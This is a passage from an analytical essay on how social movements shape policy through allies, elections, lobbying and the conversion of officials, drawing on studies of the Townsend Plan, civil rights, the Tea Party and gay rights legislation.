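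The evidence for joint effects also has a weakness, which Giugni acknowledges. He had at most about twenty yearly observations, used no controls, and included the product of protest and allies without including each separately. That product can rise even if only one of them rises. Friendly statements alone had a fairly strong, though not statistically significant, relationship with national environmental spending, while protest alone had almost none. The apparent joint effect may therefore come in large part from the statements.

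### Civil rights protest and its surroundings

The American civil rights movement is hard to separate from its surroundings. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) studied the movement from 1955 to 1985. They tried to explain the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organizations, and the budget of the US Commission on Civil Rights, which they used as their measure of policy. One set of models used "structural" conditions, nearly all measured in the same year as the outcome. The other used "signals" that activists might notice, mostly measured a year earlier.

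In the structural models, all three outcomes were higher under a Democratic president. The expected number of protests was 76% higher, although this estimate was only marginally significant. The commission's budget was about $1.25 million higher in 1982 dollars, compared with an average of $7.8 million. If an ally in the White House both encourages protest and raises the budget, protest and spending will rise together even if protest achieves nothing. Meyer and Minkoff controlled for the president's party, still found that the budget was higher in years with more protest, and concluded that protest matters.

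They write that the conditions that produce movements also produce policy change, so analysts can go wrong by leaving protest out of the explanation or by giving it all the credit.

One of their background conditions, for example, marks the years after 1965, when the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act were in force. The budget was about $2.4 million higher in those years. If protest helped to pass those laws, controlling for the period excludes one of the movement's greatest achievements from its estimated effect and leaves only the smaller effect of protest in a given year.

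The number of Black members of Congress raises the same difficulty. It rose from 3 to 21 over the period, and each additional member was associated with about 15% less protest. Meyer and Minkoff first treat this number as a sign that government was open to the movement, but later suggest that it could be one of the movement's results. On the first interpretation, activists protested less because the government had become more welcoming. On the second, they protested less because they had helped to win seats and had moved some of their work inside government. The statistical result is consistent with both interpretations, but the movement helped create its allies only if the second is right.

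Ramos objects in *Opportunity for Whom* that conditions measured in the same year as an outcome can only be shown to correlate with it. Meyer and Minkoff's results for policy are open to this objection, since none of their signals, which were mostly measured a year earlier, was significantly related to the budget. Meyer and Minkoff also fitted eight explanatory variables to 31 years of data.

Ramos then showed how much such choices can matter in a study of protest by Aboriginal people in Canada from 1951 to 2000. He ran each analysis three ways, using conditions in the same year, conditions in the previous year, and year-to-year changes. Among the people he calls Traditionalists and Warriors, more Supreme Court rulings on Aboriginal issues were associated with more protest in the same year but less in the following year. Five of his six protest models using year-to-year changes were not statistically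 significant overall. Ramos studied protest rather than policy, but researchers studying policy face the same choices.

### Does the model take allies as given?

Nothing goes wrong with the theory if movements make their own allies. Amenta and colleagues call the influence between movements and states "recursive" because it runs both ways. Research on the Townsend Plan provides evidence that the movement helped elect allies and that those allies then affected policy. Amenta, Carruthers and Zylan found in 1992 that stronger Townsend mobilization made candidates endorsed by the movement more likely to win. *Age for Leisure?* then found that endorsed legislators increased spending on old-age programs once in office, and that senators' votes on the 1939 pension proposal depended partly on the movement's electoral activity.

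The difficulty is that each of the two links has other possible explanations.

One problem is that the Townsend movement chose carefully which candidates to endorse. *Design for Living*, a 1936 article in The Harvard Crimson, reports that the Townsend clubs refused to run their own candidates and instead bargained with both parties, supporting whoever promised to vote for their pension plan. A candidate in a district full of elderly voters had good reason to make that promise and a good chance of winning on it. The clubs may therefore have endorsed politicians who would have won and raised pensions anyway. Comparing endorsed legislators with their colleagues mixes the movement's influence with differences that already existed.

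Public opinion could also have produced strong clubs, friendly legislators and generous pensions all at once. *Age for Leisure?* found that the movement had influence even after controlling for opinion, which makes it much harder to argue that the popularity of pensions explains everything. But the movement may have partly shaped that opinion. At its peak it had about two million members in 8,000 clubs, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Townsend Plan* (2024), and a campaign that large probably changed some minds. If so, controlling for opinion would remove a real part of the movement's effect and could understate its influence, although omitting the control could overstate it.

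Pension spending may also have affected who won office. Ternullo's *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* studied the growth of Old-Age Assistance between 1932 and 1940, the same program that *Age for Leisure?* examined. Where states made the payments more generous, turnout rose in counties with many elderly people. Covering a larger share of the elderly did not have this effect. Generous pensions may therefore have brought out voters who elected pension supporters. If so, a link between endorsed legislators and high spending would not be entirely due to the legislators' actions.

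Even if the Townsend movement created its allies, it did not create enough to win its main demand. The UCI School of Social Sciences puts the Townsend caucus in Congress at more than 100 members by the late 1930s. But in 1939 the House rejected Townsend's own bill 302 to 97, as Time reported. The Senate vote that *Age for Leisure?* analyzed was probably the one in Voteview's *76th Congress > Senate > Vote 61*, on a federal pension of $40 a month for people aged 60 or over who were not working. The proposal failed 55 to 16. A movement can make individual senators more likely to vote its way and still lose badly. With only 16 votes in favor, a few senators could also have a large effect on the paper's statistical results.

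### Designs that could separate the explanations

The following designs improve on comparing states that have allies with states that don't, but each addresses only some of the rival explanations.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can help to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The order in which movements, allies and policies appear | That an ally who arrived later caused the movement's earlier growth | Whether public opinion moved first and produced both |
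| Case histories | Documents showing who did what, and when | Claims of credit that contradict the order of events | What would have happened without the movement, and how typical the case is |
| Close elections | Places where a friendly candidate narrowly won or narrowly lost | That public opinion explains why the winner's state adopted the policy | Whether the movement produced the winner |
| Random assignment | Districts or officials that advocates chose by lot, and those they left alone | Public opinion and reverse causation, for the tactic tested | The effect of a whole movement over many years |

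Timing is the easiest of these to check, since it often needs only better dates. If clubs grew strong in 1934 and their ally won in 1936, her time in office can't explain their growth. But activists may have joined in 1934 because she already seemed likely to win, so the order of events can mislead when people anticipate the outcome.

Case histories can supply the detail that yearly figures lack. Amenta and colleagues set a demanding standard for claiming that a movement had influence. A scholar should show that it changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key representatives, or how fast or in what way officials carried out a law. The same standard suits claims that a movement made an ally. Letters and newspapers might show whether a candidate favored pensions before the clubs approached him, and whether he was already ahead. Scholars can also combine case histories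 with other methods, as *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* did for California, so that they don't rely too heavily on any one. Later, Amenta and co-authors found episodes in which the pension movement's actions backfired, which is some reassurance that scholars doing this kind of research don't automatically credit movements with success.

*Age for Leisure?* also used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each state by how fully it fits descriptions such as "strong movement" or "friendly government," and then looks for combinations that accompany generous pensions. The method suits a theory that requires several conditions at once, but it can't by itself show whether one of them produced another.

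Comparing close elections is more like running an experiment. A state where the friendly candidate won by half a point should resemble one where she lost by half a point, in public opinion and most other respects. If only the first state adopts the policy, the ally probably made the difference. Researchers could also use these races to check whether allies encourage movements, by comparing how fast clubs grow after narrow wins and after narrow losses. They would need many such races, and the results would apply best to places where elections are close.

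A movement can choose at random where to send its volunteers, even though nobody can randomly assign strong movements to states. Suppose it wants to win 40 districts, has volunteers for only 20, and picks those 20 at random. If its candidates win 12 of those races and 8 of the others, the best estimate is that the volunteers raised the chance of gaining an ally by 20 percentage points, though chance alone could easily produce a difference that size in so few districts. Researchers could take the estimate from a larger trial and multiply it by an estimate from close elections of what an ally does for the policy, as in the invented example. This assumes that an ally who owes her seat to the volunteers will do as much for the policy as one who won narrowly for other reasons. She might do more out of gratitude or conviction, or less if her district is hostile and she worries about the next election.

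## Can movements elect officials who then act for them?

Electing a friendly candidate helps a movement only if its support made her more likely to win, if she behaves differently in office from the rival she beat, and if that difference affects policy. Multiplying these together gives the expected gain:

*gain = change in the chance of winning × difference in conduct × power over the outcome*

Suppose a movement wants a state legislature to pass a bill, and its volunteers raise a candidate's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. If elected, she has an 80% chance of championing the bill, compared with 20% for her rival. A champion in that seat would raise the bill's chance of passing by 15 percentage points. The volunteers have therefore raised the bill's chance of becoming law by 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.009, or about 0.9 percentage points.

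The same volunteers could have gone elsewhere:

| Race | Change in chance of winning | Difference in conduct | Power over the outcome | Gain for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, hostile rival | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.9 points |
| Close race, rival almost as friendly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 points |
| Safe seat, likely committee chair | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 points |

A group's win rate doesn't show any of this. A group that endorses only candidates in safe seats can truthfully report that 95% of them won, even if it changed almost nothing.

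The three numbers also depend on one another. A movement that picks a more committed candidate increases the difference in conduct, but voters may like her less, and colleagues in office may be less willing to work with her.

### How much it matters who wins

The difference in conduct is hard to measure because districts differ. Democrats in Congress vote to the left of Republicans, but they also tend to come from more left-wing places. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) dealt with this by studying 915 US House elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the vote. Luck largely decides which party wins races that close.

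They measured conduct mainly by scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that picks about 20 important votes in each Congress and rates members from 0 to 100. Democrats who had narrowly won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who had narrowly won in similar districts, so a tiny difference in the vote moved the representative's score by nearly half the scale.

Lee and colleagues also wanted to know whether voters change what politicians do or only choose among them. Many economists had assumed that competition for votes pulls both parties toward the center. If so, a politician in a weak electoral position should moderate more than one in a strong position. Close races provide a test, because the party that narrowly wins a seat has an incumbent's advantage at the next election.

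The researchers therefore looked at voting records after the *next* election. Districts that had narrowly chosen a Democrat the first time now had representatives who scored 21.2 points higher than those in districts that had narrowly chosen a Republican. This gap could have arisen in two ways:

- **Electing.** A party that holds a seat is more likely to win it again. Narrowly winning the first race raised a party's chance of winning the next by 48 percentage points. Multiplying 0.48 by the 47.6-point difference between the parties gives 22.8 points.
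- **Affecting.** A Democrat who already holds the seat can afford to vote further left than a Democrat who has to take it from a Republican. This effect is whatever remains of the 21.2 points after subtracting the 22.8, which is slightly less than zero.

So electing accounts for the whole gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters in general elections "merely elect" policies. They suggest that candidates can't credibly promise to be more moderate than they are, so voters get the policies the winner already favored.

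The result has held up well. Before the close election, the two groups of districts had representatives with similar records, as they should if luck decided the winner. The pattern appears in every decade and with other measures of voting, including one based on nearly all recorded votes. Button, in *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies'*, reran the analysis with newer statistical methods and checked whether candidates could arrange to finish just above 50% of the vote. FORRT's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists his replication as successful.

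A later study, Jones and Walsh's *How Do Voters Matter*, partly contradicts this. It used the redrawing of district boundaries after the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses and found that when a district gained Democratic voters, its representative's votes moved left. This happened partly because the district became more likely to elect a Democrat, but individual representatives also changed how they voted. Lee and colleagues compared politicians who had similar voters but different electoral security, while Jones and Walsh studied districts whose voters changed. The two findings may be compatible, because a legislator could pay attention to who lives in her district without caring much whether she is likely to win by two points or by ten.

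These results suggest that a movement can achieve more by replacing an incumbent than by trying to frighten them toward the center. The benefit of a narrow win also lasts beyond one term. If holding a seat always added 48 percentage points to a party's chance of winning the next election, one extra win would be worth 1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + …, or about 1.9 terms.

But the 47.6 points measure the difference between a Democrat and a Republican across the whole liberal agenda. That is a fair guide for a movement whose cause divides the parties as sharply as that agenda does. If a cause has equal support in both parties, Democrats and Republicans could act the same on it, on average, and the movement would have to find out where individual candidates stand.

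Lee and colleagues also take the candidates' views as given and don't examine how the candidates got on the ballot. They point out that primaries could matter more than general elections if voters only choose between fixed positions. A movement that recruits a candidate or contests a primary is working at this earlier stage, when candidates are chosen.

A voting score cannot identify champions or measure a member's power over the outcome, because each House member has one of 435 votes and most votes are not close.

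### Can protest change who wins?

Protests tend to be largest where opinion is already moving the protesters' way, so it is hard to tell how much they add.

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. The conservative Tea Party movement held its first large national protests on April 15, 2009, the day US income taxes are due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in more than 500 places, with lower turnout where it rained. Rain on a single day is unrelated to local politics once researchers account for how often each place gets rain in April. The study could therefore compare rainy and dry counties, 2,758 in all, counting a tenth of an inch or more as rain.

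The effects were still visible in the November 2010 congressional elections, a year and a half later. In counties where it had stayed dry, Republican votes as a share of the population were about 1 percentage point higher, or 7% of the average Republican vote. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed. Across congressional districts, a dry day raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points. Dry places also had more local organizers, gave more money to a Tea Party campaign committee, and held larger rallies the following year, which suggests that the first rally worked mainly by building an organization.

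If rain affected votes only by keeping people away, each additional protester brought in about 12 Republican votes. Madestam and colleagues extrapolate from this to between 3.2 million and 5.8 million extra votes nationwide, but I would not rely on those totals. Rain may also have affected voters by reducing news coverage, and the low end of the statistical range gives a much smaller number. The basic finding is more reliable, because when the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced a combined effect as large as the actual rally day's.

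The extra votes went to Republicans whether or not they shared the Tea Party's views. This mattered less to the Tea Party than it would to many movements, because nearly any Republican would vote closer to its wishes than nearly any Democrat.

Sitting members of Congress responded too. In 2010, members from dry districts scored 3 to 4 points higher on the American Conservative Union's 100-point scale than members from wet ones, which is equivalent to about one more conservative vote out of 24. Democrats from dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire, but this estimate is uncertain because only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired and the estimated effect is twice the average rate.

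A rough calculation suggests that in a tied race, a movement can expect a larger shift from helping to replace an incumbent than from changing the incumbent's behavior. The average Democrat and the average Republican were about 85 points apart on the conservative scale. If forecasts of the vote share have a standard error of 4 points, a gain of 1.9 points would raise a candidate's chance of winning a tied race by about 18 percentage points. Multiplying 0.18 by 85 gives an expected shift of about 15 points, compared with 3 or 4 from the incumbent's change in behavior. In safe seats, which make up most of the House, the extra votes are unlikely to change who wins, so the movement can expect little beyond the incumbent's small response.

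Gillion and Soule (2018), in *The Impact of Protest on Elections in the United States*, cover a much longer period with a weaker design. They matched more than 23,000 protests reported in newspapers to House elections between 1960 and 1990. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Potency of Political Protests*, they rated each protest's prominence from one to nine, using criteria such as whether it had more than 100 participants, lasted more than a day, drew police, or led to injuries or arrests.

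Protests for liberal causes helped Democratic candidates, and protests for conservative causes helped Republicans. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018), a wave of liberal protest in a district raised the Democrat's vote share by 2% on average and lowered the Republican's by 6%, while conservative protest did the reverse. These figures are puzzling because one side's gain should equal the other's loss in a two-party vote. Perhaps they come from separate calculations for each party. The direction of the effect seems better established than its size.

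Gillion and Soule's statistical model accounts for earlier years, but it doesn't use anything like rainfall, which changes protest turnout without changing discontent, to separate the effect of protest from that of the discontent behind it. In *How Protests Change Parties and Elections* (Niskanen Center, 2020), the political scientist Michael Heaney reports that the amount of protest depends on which party holds the presidency, with liberals marching more under Republican presidents. The president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections even without marches, so some of the apparent effect of protest may be this ordinary swing.

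### Getting committed candidates onto the ballot

Gillion and Soule also found that as liberal protest in a district grew more intense, the chance that an experienced Democrat would challenge the incumbent rose from 20% to 50%. Conservative protest had no such effect on Republican challengers, perhaps because there was so little of it. About 90% of the protests in the 1960s and 1970s were on the left.

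Protest may encourage ambitious politicians to run by showing them that an incumbent is vulnerable. Abner Mikva, a liberal, ran in Illinois in 1968, for example, when his district had 40 protests. He beat the Democratic incumbent in the primary and then the Republican. But an experienced challenger who runs because the incumbent looks weak may care little about what the protesters want.

*The Impacts of Social Movements on the Political Process* (Andrews, 1997) compared Mississippi's counties over two decades. Where civil rights activists had built stronger local organizations in the early 1960s, more Black residents later registered to vote, Black candidates received more votes, and more of them won office. Andrews accounted for other differences between counties, such as the size of the Black population. The officials probably did not create the movement, since the organizing began long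 before their elections, when almost no Black Mississippians held office.

White officials resisted this. In 1966, the state legislature let counties elect their supervisors countywide, so a white majority across the county could outvote a Black majority in one district. A movement's opponents may respond to its candidates by changing the election rules.

Andrews still thinks that protest often fails to change institutions. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Washington People* (2025), he says that there has recently been a lot of activism but only modest signs of the political power needed to turn it into institutional change. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but his own research did find a movement that acquired such power. His evidence for that was local organization built years before the elections.

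The way a movement recruits members can also lose it votes. *Corn, Klansmen, and Coolidge* (McVeigh, Myers and Sikkink 2004) makes this argument about the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, which attracted members by drawing a sharp line between native-born white Protestants and everybody else. People on the favored side of such a line may join enthusiastically, but everyone on the other side has a reason to vote against the group's candidates. A movement can grow quickly with a few percent of the population, but a candidate usually needs close to half the voters.

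Individual candidates can also lose votes by taking unpopular positions. Malzahn and Hall (2024) studied Republicans who publicly denied the result of the 2020 presidential election. In statewide races in 2022, these candidates did about 3.2 percentage points worse than other Republicans, after adjusting for differences between states and offices. Many voters tolerated the position, but a gap of that size can decide a close race.

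Whether a movement should accept such a loss depends on the district. Suppose it can help either a committed or a lukewarm candidate win a party's nomination. If elected, the committed candidate has an 80% chance of championing the movement's bill, the lukewarm candidate has a 50% chance, and the opposing party's nominee has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the committed candidate would get 3.2 points less of the vote than the lukewarm one, and that forecasts again have a standard error of 4 points.

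| | Lukewarm nominee: chance of winning | Committed nominee: chance of winning | Chance that the seat yields a champion: lukewarm | Chance that the seat yields a champion: committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied district | 50% | 21% | 30% | 25% |
| District where the lukewarm nominee expects 60% of the vote | 99% | 96% | 50% | 77% |

The movement does slightly better with the lukewarm candidate in the tied district, but much better with the committed one in the safe district. This is an argument for fighting primaries in safe seats, as left-wing groups did in 2018 when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defeated Joe Crowley in New York and Ayanna Pressley defeated Mike Capuano in Massachusetts.

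In some countries, movements can avoid this problem by forming their own parties. Almeida (2010), in *Social Movement Partyism*, describes how Bolivia's Movement Toward Socialism grew out of coca growers' unions in the late 1990s, after changes to electoral law opened up municipal elections and gave the provinces more seats in the national congress. The party became the largest in the opposition and joined street protests against the government's plans to export natural gas. Evo Morales, who led the coca growers, won the presidency in 2005 and decreed the nationalization of gas the next year.

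This is one of the clearest cases of a movement electing an official who then acted for it. But Almeida names conditions that not every movement has. Alliances between movements and opposition parties lasted when most of the public already opposed the government's economic policies and many people belonged to both the party and the movement. Multiparty systems also helped. In the United States, a movement's candidates nearly always have to join one of two existing parties, which have other supporters to satisfy.

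### Parties that reward a movement and parties that ignore it

Schlozman (2015), in *When Movements Anchor Parties*, compares five American movements that tried to gain a lasting place in a major party. Organized labor succeeded with the Democrats in the 1930s and 1940s, and the Christian Right succeeded with the Republicans from the late 1970s. He calls these two movements "anchors" because they held their parties to certain priorities for decades. The abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War failed to become anchors.

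Schlozman argues that party leaders accept a movement when they expect the alliance to help them win majorities. Unions and churches could offer money, volunteers and networks that reached millions of voters, which the parties could not easily have built themselves. The antiwar movement had passionate supporters but much less to offer, and many Democratic leaders thought it would lose them votes.

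This is close to the political mediation model, with a party in place of an individual official. It too needs evidence from before the alliance formed, such as counts of union members and campaign donations, to avoid circular reasoning. Even with that evidence, five cases allow only a rough comparison.

Anchoring a party did not get either movement everything it wanted. Labor spent decades trying to repeal the Taft-Hartley Act, which a Republican Congress passed in 1947 to restrict unions. Democrats often controlled both Congress and the presidency in those decades but never repealed it. The Christian Right waited more than forty years for its greatest victory, which came in 2022 when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion with the votes of three justices appointed by a Republican president and confirmed by a Republican Senate. Someone who studied only the movement's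 first twenty years in the party might have concluded that Republicans were making promises they did not intend to keep.

Other loyal groups get much less. Frymer (1999), in *Uneasy Alliances*, calls this electoral capture. His main example is Black Americans, who have voted overwhelmingly for Democrats since the 1960s. Republicans made little effort to win their votes, which left Black voters without an alternative to the Democrats. Democratic leaders worried about losing white swing voters, so they had a reason to keep Black voters' concerns off the agenda, and they could do so without losing Black voters' support.

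Capture can make the difference in conduct between two candidates look larger than it is. A movement might compare their past votes and correctly find that the Democrat is far more supportive. But if Democratic leaders never bring the movement's bill to a vote, electing her makes little practical difference on that issue, and the movement may get no law even if it elects many allies like her.

Schlozman and Frymer both describe groups that were loyal to one party, so loyalty alone can't explain why some were rewarded and others ignored. What the party fears losing probably matters more. Black voters could not credibly threaten to vote Republican. Union members might not have voted Republican either, but unions could withhold money and campaign workers from a particular Democrat. Voters can also threaten to stay home, though that risks electing the worse candidate. The Townsend clubs avoided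 depending on either party by bargaining with both, but only movements whose cause has not yet become partisan can do this.

### Selling out and compromise

Even a candidate who comes from the movement may disappoint it. Engler and Engler, in *Can movements keep politicians from inevitably selling out*, describe the pressures on a newly elected progressive in Washington. Party leaders control committee assignments and expect members to raise money for the party. One Republican congressman said leaders had told new members that committee seats had prices. Former representative Steve Israel recalled spending up to four hours a day raising money after 2010. New members hear mostly from established experts, consultants and lobbyists. Those who keep dissenting may lose funding or face well-financed opponents, and critics may call them extremists.

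After the 2018 primaries, the campaign committee for House Democrats announced that it would not do business with consultants who worked against sitting members. This made it harder to unseat incumbents in primaries, as Ocasio-Cortez and Pressley had done.

Engler and Engler argue that personal integrity is not enough to withstand such pressure. In their view, a movement politician is someone who relies on grassroots organizations, which can supply small donations, volunteers, trained staff and allies in the legislature. Bernie Sanders, for example, raised more than $231 million from 2.8 million donors in 2016. This account of how co-optation might work is sensible, but Engler and Engler support such movements and rely on anecdotes. They don't compare politicians who had this backing with similar ones who lacked it, so it is unclear how much the backing helps.

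Their account also has to fit with research Lee and colleagues cite showing that members of Congress rarely change their voting positions over their careers. If politicians commonly sell out, they must do so mostly in ways that voting records don't capture. A representative could remain an ally who votes with the movement but stop being a champion who writes its bills and presses party leaders to schedule them. A group that monitors only votes would miss the change.

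On the other hand, a champion who refuses to compromise may achieve little. *Friends or Foes* (2016) followed more than 12,000 environmental bills in the US Congress from 1973 to 1996. Bills did better when their sponsors' environmental voting records were near the middle of Congress than when they were more extreme. Congress also passed environmental bills faster when there were more environmental lobbying organizations, while protest by sponsors' constituents made no difference to the speed.

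So the most committed sponsors seem to have less power over the outcome, which can cancel out the advantage of their commitment. A movement that relies only on elections might send ten passionate members to Congress and get ten bills that never pass. Another possible explanation for the finding is that moderates sponsor milder bills, which are easier to pass whoever sponsors them. Counting laws passed would give a small grant program the same weight as a national limit on pollution.

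Suppose a committed sponsor's bill would do everything the movement wants but has a 2% chance of passing, while a moderate's bill would do a third as much and has a 12% chance. The moderate's bill has twice the expected value (0.12 × ⅓ = 0.04, compared with 0.02). If the milder law would also satisfy the public and end interest in the issue for ten years, the movement might reasonably prefer to wait. If it would create an agency that could later do more, the case for compromise is even stronger. People who disagree about whether a compromise is selling out often disagree about which of these effects is more likely.

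Movements also tend to judge officials against their promises, but it is more useful to compare them with whoever would otherwise hold the seat. An official who delivers a third of what she promised is a gain if her rival would have delivered nothing, but a poor choice if the movement could have nominated someone who would have won the same seat and delivered half.

An official whom a movement helped elect should get something specific in return for a compromise, such as a colleague's vote, a place on the right committee or a stronger clause elsewhere in the bill. An official who repeatedly gives ground and can't say what she got for it has probably been co-opted. By then the movement may have few remedies short of a primary challenge, so it has reason to examine a candidate's past work as well as her pledges before helping her win.

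## Can lobbying and protest win over officials already in office?

Most incumbents keep their seats at any given election, so a movement has to deal mainly with officials it did not choose. Lee and colleagues found that House members barely changed how they voted when their seats became less secure, which suggests sitting officials are hard to influence. But the study measured whole voting records, and a movement usually wants something narrower, such as one vote on one bill or a few weeks of a legislator's time.

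An official might come to believe something new, for example that a common chemical is dangerous. She might take a new public position by voting, speaking or cosponsoring bills differently. Or she might already agree with the movement and start working harder for it.

These changes in belief, position and effort don't always go together. *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* (Karol 2023), a study of gay rights in American politics, recounts that Barack Obama supported same-sex marriage in 1996, dropped that position as he sought higher office, and endorsed it again as president in 2012. His private beliefs may not have changed each time his public position did. Officials can also work harder for a cause without changing how they vote, as when an ally becomes a champion.

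### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbying is mainly a way to help allies do more.

They find the usual alternative explanations, persuasion and vote-buying, unconvincing. If lobbyists worked by persuasion, they should concentrate on undecided legislators. If they bought votes with campaign donations, the prices would be implausibly low. One careful analysis of farm groups implied that they had bought votes with an extra $180 in donations during debate on the 1985 farm bill, and $130 in 1990. Vote-buying also wouldn't explain why legislators welcome think tanks and charities that have no money to give them and few members to mobilize.

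Hall and Deardorff note that influencing a bill takes work. A legislator must draft proposals, find supporters and negotiate, and she has limited time and several other causes. A lobbyist who specializes in one issue can give her research, speeches, and information about which colleagues are wavering. This help lets her do more without changing her goals.

Suppose a legislator's office has 1,000 hours of staff time and spends 100 of them on clean air. A lobbyist saves the staff 100 hours by writing material they would otherwise have written. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, clean air gains only 10 hours. An office that spends 40% of its time on clean air would give it 40 of the saved hours, so the lobbyist achieves more by helping the more committed ally.

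The lobbyist can do better by offering an hour of help on clean air for every hour the office spends on it. If the office keeps spending 100 hours, the total rises to 200, and the office may decide to spend more because each hour it spends now achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles this matching grant, since a lobbyist can't introduce an amendment or bargain with a committee chair without the legislator.

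They predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially those who can get things done, such as committee leaders. They expect lobbyists to avoid opponents and seldom approach the uncommitted, who might waste the help. This is a plausible account of how a movement turns an ally into a champion. It also suggests that groups with little money can lobby effectively, because legislators value good research from people who share their aims.

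The theory fits lobbyists' known habits, but it is hard to test by comparing legislators. If lobbyists choose the most committed and capable allies, those allies will work harder than their colleagues even if the lobbyists achieve nothing. Researchers can also underestimate lobbying, because a lobbyist may tell an ally which colleagues are undecided, and the ally may then win them over. Researchers who looked only at whom the lobbyist met would not attribute those votes to lobbying.

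Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to try persuasion when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote will probably settle the matter, and the result is in doubt, but they think this combination is fairly uncommon. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a working paper on Congress, is consistent with their view. It finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts and estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on votes. But it infers lobbying contacts from campaign contributions, which are an imperfect guide to who met whom.

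Pressure from constituents can also affect how hard legislators work for or against a bill. If a campaign persuades many parents that air pollution harms children with asthma, a legislator who already favors clean air may work harder for it, and an undecided one may switch sides. A firm opponent may still vote no but do less to fight the bill, so that voters can't easily blame her for the result. That may help the movement almost as much as gaining another ally.

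### How sitting politicians change sides

Using voting records, Poole (2007) found in *Changing minds?* that members of Congress adopt a consistent ideological position once elected and keep it. On this evidence, a movement that wants a more sympathetic Congress has to elect new members rather than convert sitting ones.

Karol disagrees, at least about single issues. He tracked which members of Congress cosponsored the main bill against anti-gay discrimination. In 1974, Bella Abzug sponsored it with one cosponsor. All Democrats in Congress now support gay rights, while most Republicans have changed little.

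Karol used a formula that divides the growth in Democratic support into parts. Suppose a party has 250 members, of whom 200 stay and 50 leave. If support among those who stay rises from 30% to 40%, that adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points to the party's overall support. If 20% of the departing members supported the bill and 60% of their replacements do, replacing them adds 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. The formula has another term for changes in the party's number of seats.

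| Democrats' support for the main bill | Conversion | Replacement | Change in number of seats | Total rise | Conversion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1975–1992 | 22.6 points | 7.1 | 1.1 | 30.8 | 73% |
| Senate, 1979–1992 | 15.5 points | 3.3 | 3.7 | 22.5 | 69% |
| House, 1993–2004 | 16.7 points | 16.8 | −4.9 | 28.6 | 58% |
| Senate, 1993–2004 | 19.4 points | 23.9 | −8.9 | 34.3 | 57% |

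Conversion accounts for most of the total rise in every row. In the later figures, though, replacement contributed at least as much as conversion in both chambers, and conversion's share exceeds half only because of the negative numbers beside it. But the formula probably understates conversion, since some members who left would have changed their minds if they had stayed.

Cosponsoring a bill is easier than casting a decisive vote, but some senators changed their votes as well. In 1993 Congress wrote into law a policy that barred openly gay people from the armed forces, and it repealed the policy in 2010. Karol identified 31 senators who took a position both times. Seven of them, all Democrats by 2010, switched from supporting the ban to opposing it. The motion to end debate on repeal needed 60 votes and got 63, so it would have failed if four of the seven had not switched.

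In the House, most of the change on this policy came from turnover, as one would expect over seventeen years. Even so, of the 75 Democrats who served throughout, 31 voted for the ban in 1993 and only 12 voted to keep it in 2010. All 40 Republicans who served throughout favored the ban in 1993, and only one voted for repeal.

Karol attributes this contrast to the parties' coalitions. Gay rights activists became donors, campaign workers and organizers in the Democratic Party, while conservative Christians gained a similar place among Republicans. Public opinion moved too, but senators from the same state increasingly disagreed. In 2003 and 2004, thirteen states had one senator from each party. The Human Rights Campaign, the largest gay rights lobby, gave the median Democrat among them a score of 75 out of 100 and the median Republican a zero.

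This is good evidence that voters' opinions alone can't explain who switched, but it doesn't show how many members the activists converted by lobbying. A Democrat might have switched because of a meeting with activists, fear of a primary challenge, a gay relative or a change among her supporters, and each would look the same in Karol's data.

### Why both findings can hold

A general voting score summarizes hundreds of votes. If a member casts 500 votes in a term and only five concern gay rights, she can reverse herself on all five and change just 1% of her record. Poole would therefore find her consistent even though Karol would count her as a convert.

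A politician may have to change position on an issue to keep the same place in her party. In the 1970s, a mainstream Democrat could oppose gay rights, but decades later she could not. A member who began as a moderate Democrat and wanted to remain one had to move with her colleagues. The Democrats who switched to opposing the ban on gay people serving in the military were mostly moderates, more conservative on average than those who had opposed it from the start. Karol (2009) similarly argues in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of an earlier book, that many of the parties' defining positions are recent even though legislators' overall positions are stable.

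Poole's finding also has limits even when judged by general voting scores. By simple calculations from these scores, members who moved while in office account for about half of the recent increase in polarization in Congress. But they mostly moved away from the center, which offers little hope to a movement that wants to win over the other party's members.

The practical lesson for movements is to ask officials for changes they can make without changing their overall politics. A conservative may accept a clean-air rule as a way to protect hunters or children. Becoming an environmentalist in general would be the kind of change that Poole rarely found.

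### New issues without party lines

Abortion shows how officials behave before the parties have taken sides. Karol and Thurston's *From Personal to Partisan* examines the California State Assembly, which first voted on the issue in 1967. That year's bill legalized abortion in cases of rape or incest or to protect the mother's health. Only 26% of Catholic members voted for it, compared with 75% of other members. Party mattered much less, with 71% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans in favor. Governor Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed the bill.

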